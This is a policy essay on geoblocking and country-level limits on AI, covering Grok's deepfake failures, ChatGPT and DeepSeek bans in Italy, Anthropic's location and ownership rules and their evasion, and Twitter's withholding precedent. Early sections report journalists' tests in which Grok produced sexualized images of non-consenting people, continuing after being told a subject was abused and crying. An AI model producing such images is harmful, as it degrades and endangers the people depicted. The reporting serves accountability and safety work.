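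Within a week of introducing a geoblock whose reach it had never defined, X added a worldwide restriction, according to the companies. Their lawyers later told a Dutch court that by January 20 the companies had introduced strict safeguards "globally" against images of real people in revealing clothing. These covered Grok within X, the Grok account and the website.

### What Reuters' tests measured

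Nine reporters, six men and three women based in the United States and Britain, tested Grok before and after that change. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, asked Grok to put the people in them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the subjects had not consented. Reuters reported the tests on February 3 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries the full account.

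| | January 14–16 | January 27–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualized images produced | 45 (82 percent) | 29 (67 percent) |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. One reporter in London asked for pictures of a shy colleague in a bikini to share around the office, then added that the colleague had been abused as a child. Grok produced the pictures, and continued after the reporter wrote that the man was crying.

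These figures do not isolate the effect of the geoblock. X had not said whether it applied in Britain or in any American state, and Reuters did not report results by country. If X had restricted Britain but not the United States, there could be a large difference between the two countries that the combined figures do not show. The London case shows that Grok could produce such images for someone in Britain, but not whether X was trying to block them there.

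The figures also do not clearly show that Grok improved. If its true success rate had not changed, a difference of this size would still occur by chance about one time in ten, and the second round may have used different prompts. Many requests in the second round succeeded, a week after xAI said it had introduced worldwide safeguards. xAI might object that the standalone app was not on its list of covered services, and Reuters did not say which version of Grok each reporter used.

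Grok also gave users little information about its refusals. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases in which the reporters got no sexualized image of the intended person. In the rest, it gave no response, showed a generic error message, or generated pictures of different people who did not appear to exist. A user in a restricted country could not have told a legal restriction from a technical fault. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should at least give the legal reason.

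When Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused every time. Their developers applied the same rule wherever the user was. A developer that rejects such pictures everywhere does not have to compare national laws, and users cannot get around the rule with a VPN.

Grok's restrictions may also have worked better for women than for men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* described a test in which a male reporter had Grok remove clothing from photographs of himself. This worked for free on the app, on the website and in the chatbot on X, and the website did not require an account. If xAI built its filter around the cases in the news, most of which involved women, the filter could have missed the same request about a man.

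### The Dutch ruling and the victim's country

In March 2026 a Dutch court examined xAI's claims about its safeguards. Offlimits, a nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, had sued xAI and the two companies that run X. On March 6 the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without consent. Three days later, Offlimits uploaded a man's photograph and asked in Dutch for a video of him slowly undressing. Grok made the video without checking whether the man had consented, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026).

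The judge also noticed a contradiction in the companies' defense. They said it was impossible to generate child sexual abuse material with Grok, but also that they could not technically guarantee full compliance. They admitted that they had not tested prompts mentioning a minor's age, because doing so would be illegal. Any developer filtering illegal images faces this difficulty, but it also meant that the companies could not know whether generating such material was impossible.

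xAI argued that it should not be penalized for what malicious users did, as Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reported. The court rejected this on March 26. Users write the prompts, but the companies still have to prevent the unlawful results, as Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks the ban.

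The ban on using Grok to undress people in images protects residents of the Netherlands, wherever the user is. The judge relied on EU data protection law, under which a recognizable face is personal data. Geoblocking Dutch users would not be enough to comply, because someone in Texas could still upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht. Applying the ban by country would require knowing where the person in the picture lives, which the user's IP address doesn't show.

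Offlimits, which was on the winning side, interprets the ruling as applying worldwide because Grok does not check where victims live. The judge did not expressly order Grok to stop undressing Americans. But xAI has no obvious way to protect only Dutch residents, so a worldwide restriction is the simplest way to comply.

The judgment follows national borders more closely for images of invented children. These images show no real resident of the Netherlands whose data a court could protect, so the judge relied on Dutch tort law and banned xAI from producing or distributing them in the Netherlands. A geoblock could at least partly satisfy this ban. The court found that it had no jurisdiction to order X's American company to stop enabling the spread of images of fictional people outside the country. The same model may therefore need a worldwide restriction on images of real residents but, as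 far as Dutch law is concerned, only a national one on images of invented children.

In July 2026 another victim, the British Labour member of Parliament Jess Asato, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok against sexualized images of her, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Investigations without a decision

Regulators have moved more slowly than the Dutch court. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26, 2026, into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. It had not announced an outcome by early December, when Vergnolle called the case a crucial test of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included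 Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item".

Ofcom began investigating X on January 12. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties concerning illegal content to make faster progress, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts without a completed age check could view some pornography on X. X fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had not yet decided whether X broke the law and planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

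Some of the images remained online. In June 2026, the magazine WIRED found that Grok's website was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women, including the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The deepfakes were already on xAI's own site, and xAI could have removed them as X removes a post, so the difficulty of predicting new answers does not explain this failure.

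## Restricting who may use an AI model by country

Governments and providers can both restrict who uses an AI model by country. A government may block a foreign AI service, usually to protect its residents' data, control what they read or favor local companies. A provider may refuse to serve another country because operating there is legally risky or because it doesn't want that country's companies and armed forces to have its technology.

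A provider has more reason to enforce an exclusion it chose than one a government imposed. When a government blocks a service, the provider loses customers it wanted and gains little by looking for those who return through a VPN. A provider that wants to exclude a country can keep checking accounts and payments, and can close an account months after letting the user in.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

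On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order against ChatGPT that took effect the next day. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI then blocked users in Italy. The Garante lifted the ban in late April, after the company answered its privacy concerns. Italy had used a total ban to obtain narrower changes, as Malaysia and Indonesia later did with Grok.

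The ban was sudden and affected only one country, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbors. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent for two business days and then recovered.

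That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, about 2.4 percent published a release on a given day, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. The researchers found no significant change in these users' other activity, or in any activity by users who listed no organization, so only one of their eight comparisons for those two days was statistically significant. Even if the ban had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold about a third of the time.

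The same economists replaced this study with a larger one, which did not confirm the fall. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and checked whether each person did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. Across all users, output did not change significantly in the four working days after the ban. But Italians resolved roughly a third fewer reported bugs and requests.

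Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users suggested. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have given beginners code whose faults they could not recognize, though the researchers cannot rule out that it simply distracted beginners. The result applies to the ChatGPT of early 2023. Models now write much better code, so a similar ban today would probably hurt programmers more.

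Italians also looked for ways around the ban. The 2023 version compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale that sets each country's busiest day to 100. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, entry points to the Tor network that are hard for a website to recognize, was about 9 percent higher that week, but use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

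Searches for VPNs fell quickly, perhaps because people had found one or had lost interest. The researchers had no daily data on VPN use itself. They also point out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, so an employee might have been able to reach ChatGPT at home but not at work. The order did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, so programmers could keep using it.

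### A provider that did not cooperate

The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot. In January 2025 it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores a day earlier, which kept out most people who did not already have it. Those who had installed it could still use it, and DeepSeek's website could still be reached from Italy. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers might be false, which suggests Italians were still using the service.

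The Garante had sent a similar order to OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Italy and blocked users there, while DeepSeek disputed that it was bound by the order. If a provider will not block a country's users itself, the government needs network blocking or the help of companies such as Apple and Google to exclude it.

### ChatGPT in countries without legal access

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, each publish a list of the countries they serve. Neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. When ChatGPT was new, a user needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. In July 2024 OpenAI took further steps against traffic from unsupported countries, after it continued to detect requests from China.

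Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether OpenAI's list had kept ChatGPT out of scientific writing. They took abstracts of papers written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained software to tell the two versions apart. The software could do this because early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, including "delve" and "intricate". They then ran the software on preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal has accepted them. They counted a preprint as coming from a country without access only if none of its authors had legal access.

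By August 2023 the software detected ChatGPT in about 22 percent of abstracts from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access. Errors by the software probably don't explain the gap, because it wrongly flagged between 2 and 4.5 percent of the abstracts written before ChatGPT's release and did not consistently flag more of them from countries without access.

In the ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major competitor, use in countries without access did not differ significantly from use elsewhere. Over the whole period to early 2024, use in countries without access was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher in a sample dominated by physics, mathematics and computer science. Chinese scientists may have used other chatbots in the later months, but the gap already existed when Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese alternative,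 opened to the general public at the end of August 2023.

A product can be more popular where it is restricted if people there have more use for it and can easily get around the restriction. Scientists in China have to publish in English to reach an international audience, so a chatbot that improves their English is more useful to them than to scientists in the United States. They could also get access easily. Bao and colleagues describe a market for approved accounts and foreign phone numbers that quickly emerged.

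Strong demand also makes it hard to tell how much use the restriction prevented. Suppose that 40 percent of Chinese abstracts would have contained ChatGPT's wording if access had been legal. The restriction would then have prevented almost half of this use, even though the actual rate, 22 percent, was double the rate elsewhere.

To test this possibility, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, since demand there should be similar. Use was still higher in the restricted countries. But more than 80 percent of preprints from restricted countries came from China, so this test largely compares China with neighbors such as South Korea, which may differ from it in other ways. The study is strong evidence that a great deal of use continued despite the restriction, but weaker evidence that the restriction prevented no use at all. The researchers also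 note that scientists may be better than most people at getting around a block.

### From location to ownership

A location check cannot block a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, because the subsidiary really is in Singapore. Anthropic therefore added an ownership rule in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies subject to control from a country Anthropic does not serve, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

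Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worries about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. An Anthropic executive put the revenue lost to the rule at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

Ownership can be harder to establish than location. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 80 percent of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives the Shenzhen company 48 percent of the firm, just below the threshold. But the Shenzhen company controls the firm through the holding company, so the broader part of Anthropic's rule probably applies. To enforce it, Anthropic would have to learn about both ownership stakes, which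 it can't do from the firm's IP address.

Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, describes reports that two large companies, Ant Group and ByteDance, got around the rule by using Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Sources told the Financial Times that Ant had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "through workarounds", according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic increased its efforts to detect such use that summer.

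### Account closures in 2026

A wave of account closures followed in the autumn. On September 24 the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported in *AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* that the closures had reached the Chinese operations of Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft. Some of the closed accounts were registered in Singapore. They reportedly attracted attention because they were active on the previous Sunday, a working day in China to make up for the Mid-Autumn Festival holiday. If the report is right, these users' work schedule revealed that they were in China, which their IP addresses had not shown.

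Users in Russia lost accounts too. Jin (2026), in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN*, linked the closures to VPN use and noted that Anthropic had announced no policy change by October 3. An updated policy took effect on November 12. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, it makes access depend on both a user's location and a company's ownership, and Anthropic may check the identity of someone who connects from an unsupported region.

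Some users said that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. The policy concerns where people are and who owns their company, not their nationality. If Anthropic closed accounts because of the passport alone, it would also shut out Chinese citizens living in Paris or Toronto, whom the policy does not exclude.

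Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing gives the best indication of scale. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude's account closures, reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers the company later found to be breaking its rules. That is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of about $33 billion. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year.

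These totals cover every kind of violation, including fraud, and do not show how much came from China. 袁 describes a Chinese user who expected to lose an account because of location but lost it because Anthropic's system judged the user to be under 18. The totals also leave out anyone Anthropic failed to detect, so actual use from excluded countries could be lower or higher than they suggest.

They also don't show how often Anthropic was wrong. Users appealed about 398,000 closures, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, or roughly one in nine. But users appealed only 3.5 percent of all closures. People who had knowingly broken the rules probably had less reason to appeal, while some lawful users may have given up or opened a new account.

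Brokers in China resell access to Claude, and this market grew rapidly in 2026, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). A broker can serve many people through one approved account, so closing that account cuts them all off, but only until the broker replaces it. Buyers also have to trust the broker with everything they type.

### An order based on nationality

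In June 2026 the US Commerce Department combined the two kinds of exclusion when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, whether they were in the United States or abroad. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) explains that the department was responding to security risks in the models, after officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards.

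Under this order, an American in Munich could use the models but a German in Ohio could not, a distinction no geoblock can make. Anthropic would have had to establish the citizenship of every user, including each employee of its business customers. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the company announced on June 12 that it would "abruptly disable" both models for everyone. Americans lost access too, although the order did not target them.

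*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate, and that several accounts described it as the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order on June 30 after a review. The shutdown had lasted 18 days.

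As with the strict standard for geoblocks, the only safe way to obey was to shut out everyone.

### How open-weight models limit any exclusion

Every restriction described so far relies on requests passing through the provider's computers, where the model runs. But once the developer of an open-weight model has published its files, anyone can copy them and run the model without contacting the developer again, so closing a user's account doesn't stop that user from running a copy.

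Excluding a country from closed models therefore withholds only the advantage those models have over the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many tests to calculate that this advantage has averaged four months since January 2026. If that is right, even a perfect exclusion would leave people in China with access to models roughly as capable as the best closed models were four months earlier.

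How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on which closed model counts as the open one's equal. In a discussion of *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, a commenter compared DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, with closed models that had reached similar scores. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out about five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro but eight to nine months after OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro.

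A downloaded model is also less convenient than a chatbot. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, which an individual in Tehran or a small company in Moscow may not have. But another company can run the model and sell access to it, and a Chinese provider has no reason to exclude Chinese customers.

Leaks in the restrictions may have shortened the gap. According to 袁, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and others in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude for distillation. If this improved Chinese open-weight models, stricter enforcement might make them fall further behind. The four-month average reflects restrictions that already leak, so it does not show how large the gap would be if they worked perfectly.

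How much open-weight models matter also depends on the purpose of the restriction. DeepSeek publishes its models' files, so a company in Milan can run one on its own server without sending personal data to China. This doesn't undermine the Garante's goal of protecting that data, but it would undermine a restriction meant to keep a capability out of a country, such as Anthropic's.

### What exclusion still costs the excluded

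A four-month delay can matter to a company competing to release a product, or to a government looking for security flaws before its rivals do, but it matters less to a student who wants help with an essay. The delay recurs with each new generation of closed models, as long as open-weight developers remain behind.

People who get around an exclusion may have to pay a broker and replace accounts that the provider closes. A company can hardly build a product on a model it might lose at any time, so exclusion probably hinders businesses more than individuals, who can switch to another chatbot within minutes.

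Companies with the most to lose from breaking a contract are the most likely to comply. In June 2026 the American bank JPMorgan removed Claude from the tools its Hong Kong staff may use because of Anthropic's licensing terms (Stanciuc, 2026, *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*). JPMorgan is not a Chinese company, and a bank analyst's spreadsheets have little to do with the military uses that worry Anthropic. Its Hong Kong analysts lost access even though people across the border in Shenzhen could still buy it from brokers.

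Excluding customers also leaves them to competitors. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) says that the absence of OpenAI's products from China spurred Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies to develop their own models. The effect may extend beyond China. During the June shutdown, Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that cutting off non-Americans only drew the world's attention to China's open models. That was an opinion column, and the 18-day shutdown was too short to show whether many customers switched for good. But a European business that lost Fable 5 overnight had a practical reason to keep a copy of a model that no government could switch off.

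## Does the precedent carry over to AI?

The case for treating withholding as a precedent for AI rests on four premises:

1. Withholding let a service obey one country's law while keeping the content up elsewhere.
2. Governments and courts tolerated its leaks.
3. An AI output is like a post in the respects that matter.
4. The harms are of a kind that a partial restriction reduces.

If all four are true, restricting AI country by country is workable. The first two are about the history of posts, the third applies that history to AI, and the fourth makes the result worthwhile.

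### The least restrictive option, or an invitation

Premise 1 is correct in most cases, since people outside Turkey can still open the accounts that X hides there. Defenders of withholding add that it is the least restrictive way to obey a government. *Mind Your Tweets* (Moran, 2012) reports that Twitter's general counsel, Alex Macgillivray, said the company never wanted to withhold anything but needed tools "to do it narrowly and transparently".

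Some free-expression advocates accepted country-by-country withholding at first. EFF recalled in 2014 that it had defended Twitter's tool two years earlier as "the least terrible option", because governments often block a whole platform when a company refuses an order. OpenNet Initiative's *Twitter Announces Censorship on Country-to-Country Basis* reports that the researcher Zeynep Tufekci praised Twitter's openness about the change.

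Other groups objected immediately. Amnesty International USA called the announcement "quite alarming". Reporters Without Borders told Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey that the policy amounted to local censorship under laws that often violated international standards. It asked whether Twitter would block posts about the demands of Turkey's Kurdish minority, according to The Next Web's *Reporters Without Borders urges Twitter to reverse its decision to censor tweets* (2012). Twitter later hid from users in Turkey many posts about the Turkish army's capture of Afrin, a Kurdish-held town.

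EFF worried that building a way to withhold content by country would invite demands to use it ("if you build it, they will come"). It expected Twitter to obey courts only in countries where the company had staff or significant assets, such as Germany and Japan. By 2014 Twitter was also withholding content in Russia and Pakistan, where it had neither. In Russia it hid the account of Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist party. Twitter later reversed its decision in Pakistan, but Russia wanted it to block more. EFF (2015) reported that the head of the Russian regulator said he was "baffled" that Twitter would not block popular opponents of the government.

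Recent Turkish figures seem to support EFF's warning. According to Bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026), İFÖD found that the nearly 5,000 accounts targeted between September and November exceeded the total for more than a decade. The comparison is slightly uneven because the recent figure covers two articles of the internet law, while the older one covers only Article 8/A, on national security and public order.

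The figures also don't show that the tool caused the increase. Turkey blocked more than 232,000 websites and domain names in 2025, mostly without needing the site owners' help. A government that restricts so much would probably have sent X many orders anyway.

The companies' behavior is better evidence. In January 2024 an Ankara court ordered five platforms to block 210 items about Muhammet Yakut, a businessman accused of crimes who had accused officials of corruption. According to Freedom House's *Türkiye* (2024), a joint statement by 21 organizations, X said that the content deserved protection but withheld 12 accounts and 15 posts to keep Turkey from blocking the whole platform. Turkish officials had told X that it was the only company not fully complying. The withholding tool made it easier for X to comply, because without it X would have had to either refuse or remove the allegations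 worldwide.

Whether X should have refused depends on how serious the threat was. Turkish law allows the authorities to slow a service by up to 90 percent for ignoring a single order. The 21 organizations doubted that Turkey would keep this up for long with an election approaching, because the ruling party spends heavily on advertising on the same platforms. But Turkey blocked Instagram for eight days in August 2024. Refusing would have done real harm, though perhaps only temporarily.

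The Yakut case also shows that content withheld in one country does not always remain available in others. All the YouTube addresses on the court's list were unavailable in several other countries as well as in Turkey. It is unclear whether YouTube applied the order too widely or had another reason.

Premise 1 is therefore mostly true, but it supports less than it seems to. Although withholding is better than worldwide removal, it is better than refusal only if the government would carry out its threat.

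### Why leaks did not lead to worldwide removal

In 2015 Tanash and colleagues suspected that Twitter's country-level withholding, which was easy to evade, was the bare minimum needed to avoid a ban. They predicted that continued access to withheld content would lead to stricter location checks, and eventually to worldwide removal or a ban.

Under worldwide removal, Turkey could make an American's criticism of the Turkish government disappear in America too. Tanash and colleagues called this progression "seemingly inevitable" and withholding "fundamentally fragile".

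Eleven years later, Turkey still accepts withholding, even though X does not carry out every order. A letter from Human Rights Watch (2025) and two other groups says that X withheld İmamoğlu's main account on May 8, 2025. İFÖD records that a court also ordered a block on his international account that month, but that X had not yet hidden it in Turkey.

The Turkish authorities have escalated in other ways, by issuing more orders and pursuing the same person from account to account. *Turkey bans jailed Erdogan challenger Imamoglu’s eighth X account* (Nazli, 2026) reports that İmamoğlu's campaign office opened a new account the day after the latest ban became known.

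Turkish authorities also slow down, or throttle, entire services at tense moments. OONI's *Throttling of Social Media in Türkiye During Protests* examines two episodes in 2025, one in March after İmamoğlu's detention and the other in September during a police operation at his party's Istanbul headquarters. The first lasted about 42 hours. After the second, rights groups warned that VPNs do not reliably get around throttling, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom, which monitors human rights in Turkey. Turkey can therefore tolerate leaks on ordinary days and use a much harsher method during a protest.

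Turkey probably has little reason to demand worldwide removal. Most Turkish voters live in Turkey, and withheld accounts gain far fewer new followers. The ruling party would also lose an audience if Turkey banned X.

Regulators in other countries did attempt the last step that Tanash and colleagues predicted, which was to block content worldwide. Australia's eSafety Commissioner cited VPN use when she sought worldwide removal of the stabbing video, and France's data protection authority wanted Google to hide search results everywhere. Both failed in court, which the researchers had not foreseen.

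The judges' reasons limit what premise 2 can show about AI. In the Anne Frank case, they accepted leaks to protect lawful readers elsewhere, without holding that leaks were harmless. Ofcom accepted leaks from the suicide forum for a similar reason. That reasoning applies to an AI output only if people in other countries have a lawful interest in it.

### Checking a missing answer

Premise 3 depends on whether officials can list what they want restricted, and on whether users and outsiders can learn of the restriction and challenge it.

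Turkish courts already include Grok's public posts in blocking orders, as they do other users' posts. They have blocked at least 12 since February 2025 on grounds of national security and public order, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026). Four of these concerned allegations that a deputy minister's relative had received a civil service job without taking the required exam. The count is separate from the posts in the July 2025 order about insults to Erdoğan. In September 2025 a court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, but nobody has enforced the order.

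In 2012 Reporters Without Borders asked Twitter whether a flood of official requests would lead it to adopt "prior censorship based on subjects or keyword defined by censors". Twitter could rule that out, but a chatbot developer can't, because a chatbot's future answers can only be restricted by subject. The lawyer Faruk Çayır warns that restricting them this way could amount to preventive censorship.

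The two cases differ less in what users are told. In the Yakut case, users in Turkey often saw a message about a technical error, or an account that appeared never to have posted anything. In September 2026 the authorities blocked the X account of Yaman Akdeniz, the law professor who co-founded İFÖD. Akdeniz did not know which decision had led to the block or on what grounds, according to Bianet's *Turkey blocks X account of rights advocate monitoring online censorship* (2026). If OpenAI keeps its promise to explain legally required omissions in each response, its users will know more about what was left out than many users in Turkey know about missing posts.

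Appeals are weak for posts too, but a post has an author who wants it restored. When X withheld the account of Aslı Alpar, who edits a Turkish news site on gender and sexuality, it cited a post from 2013, Stockholm Center for Freedom reports. Alpar could publicize how weak the authorities' grounds were for hiding an entire account. When a chatbot's answer is restricted, there is no author to contest it. A student who receives an incomplete history may not know what to ask for, and the developer may prefer keeping its license to operate over challenging the restriction.

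AI differs most from this precedent in how outsiders can audit restrictions. The groups that examined the Yakut order could open each item on the court's list from inside and outside Turkey. If an item appeared abroad but not in Turkey, they knew that someone had restricted it, regardless of the error message.

An AI answer has no fixed original to compare it with, so an auditor has to compare how often answers in different countries include the same information. Suppose a chatbot's answers about a war mention the army's killing of civilians 90 percent of the time abroad but only 60 percent of the time in the army's own country. An auditor would need about 30 answers from each place to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. If the restriction reduced the rate only to 85 percent, the auditor would need nearly 700 from each.

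The researcher would also have to guess which question to ask and rule out innocent reasons for differing answers, such as different local news sources. If the developer trained a single worldwide model to please one government, asking from another country would not reveal the alteration, because every user would get the same altered answer.

Governments have reason to dislike auditors. By October 1, 2026, Turkey had also blocked the X account of a project that monitors online censorship, according to Bianet's *Turkey bans online censorship monitor's X account* (2026).

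Premise 3 therefore holds for a public Grok post but not for most private answers. This matters little when a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the refusal is obvious and few people need to study it. It matters more when a chatbot plays down official corruption, since outside checks may be the only way for the public to find out.

### Four cases

Premise 4 is true of only some harms. The premises also leave out whether the law behind a restriction deserves to be obeyed.

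#### Holocaust denial in Germany

This is the best case for country-level limits, and it is close to the example Twitter (2012) gave. A local limit is enough here because, as with the Ohio post, even a geoblock that some users get around can achieve most of the German law's purpose without removing speech that American law protects.

AI changes the case somewhat. American law protects the Ohio post because it expresses its author's belief. A chatbot that tells a pupil the gas chambers were for disinfection is giving a false answer that reflects nobody's belief, and its developer has good reason to correct that everywhere, whatever the law.

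Germany's rule would still matter when someone deliberately asks for Holocaust denial, such as a leaflet to hand out in the street. Handing it out would generally be lawful in Ohio but could be a crime in Munich. The developer could refuse the request only in Germany, or it might choose not to write such leaflets for anyone.

#### Criticism of a ruler

Suppose someone in Turkey asks a chatbot about the deputy minister's relative and the missing exam. Apart from the problem of auditing, the argument for hiding Holocaust denial would justify hiding the answer just as well. People abroad could still get the full answer, Turkey has tolerated leaks, and even with a partial restriction, fewer Turks would hear of the allegation.

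The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the restriction serves a legitimate purpose. A company can judge this by a test other than its own taste, though one could object that American companies have no business judging other countries' laws, and that Germany's ban also limits political speech. In their 2025 letter, Human Rights Watch, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and İFÖD asked platforms to require written orders, with evidence of a clear, serious and imminent danger. They also asked platforms to assess orders against international standards, which give political speech the highest protection.

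According to the letter, some of the accounts blocked after İmamoğlu's detention had no followers, so it is hard to see how they posed an imminent danger. The allegation about the exam would fail that test too, so it calls for no limit anywhere. If it is false, the people it names can reply or sue for defamation.

Germany's ban has a better claim because the law defines a specific offense and requires that the statement be suited to disturbing the public peace. Free-speech advocates may still reject it. The fifth premise distinguishes a debatable law from an order that protects officials from scrutiny, but it doesn't settle that disagreement.

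#### A sexualized image of a person in Britain

Suppose a man in Texas uses an image generator to make a fake nude of a woman in Leeds. The developer has geoblocked this use in Britain, but that doesn't stop him in Texas, just as an EU geoblock would not have stopped the man in Houston. If he posts the image on X, X could withhold it in Britain so that fewer people who know the woman see it, but strangers abroad could still see it.

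The limit therefore has to apply to users everywhere. It blocks little lawful content, mainly images that adults make of themselves or of others who consent.

It does require one definition for everyone, and a developer that follows the strictest national law will refuse some pictures that are legal in most places. Developers may reasonably accept those refusals, because they usually can't check whether the person in a photograph has consented.

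#### Help with a weapon of mass destruction

A person who obtains usable instructions for a biological weapon in one country can use them in another or send them to someone else. If a chatbot refuses to provide them in 190 countries but provides them in five, a determined user will connect through one of the five. Hardly anyone outside a government laboratory has a lawful need for such instructions, so the courts' reason for tolerating leaks does not apply.

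OpenAI takes the same approach and bars help with weapons of mass destruction in every deployment.

A partial restriction can be valuable if very few people want to do harm. If only two people sought the instructions and each had a 15 percent chance of getting them, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 28 percent. With 20 people, it would be 96 percent. But these figures hold only if attackers are no better than anyone else at getting past a block. Someone planning mass murder will try harder to get a VPN working than someone looking for a withheld post, so a country-level limit would mostly stop the people who pose the least danger.

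A worldwide refusal can fail too, because users jailbreak models, and it has no effect on an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. For this kind of harm, limits on answers therefore depend on an earlier decision about which models developers may release. Developers would have to keep the refusal narrow, since vaccine researchers ask many questions about dangerous viruses.

### Three views of what developers should do

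The four cases help explain why informed people disagree about regional limits. Each of the main views is strongest in a different case.

#### Local limits are enough

Supporters of local limits can argue from self-government. Germans and Americans have made different decisions about Holocaust denial, and neither country has agreed to follow the other's law. A worldwide rule would let the strictest government, or a company in San Francisco, decide for both. A local limit also leaves the full answer available elsewhere, and the developer can lift the limit when the law changes. If developers refuse all local limits, some governments will block whole services, as Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

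The woman in Leeds is the hardest case for this view, because a geoblock in Britain does not help her. A supporter could reply that American law should stop the man in Texas. That would work if every country with users passed and enforced a similar law, but the result would effectively be a worldwide limit.

#### Dangerous outputs must be stopped everywhere

When a harm can cross borders, outputs generated in a country without a limit can cause it in all the others. Refusing worldwide also avoids most of the problems of geoblocks, and Reuters' tests of Grok's competitors suggest it is practical.

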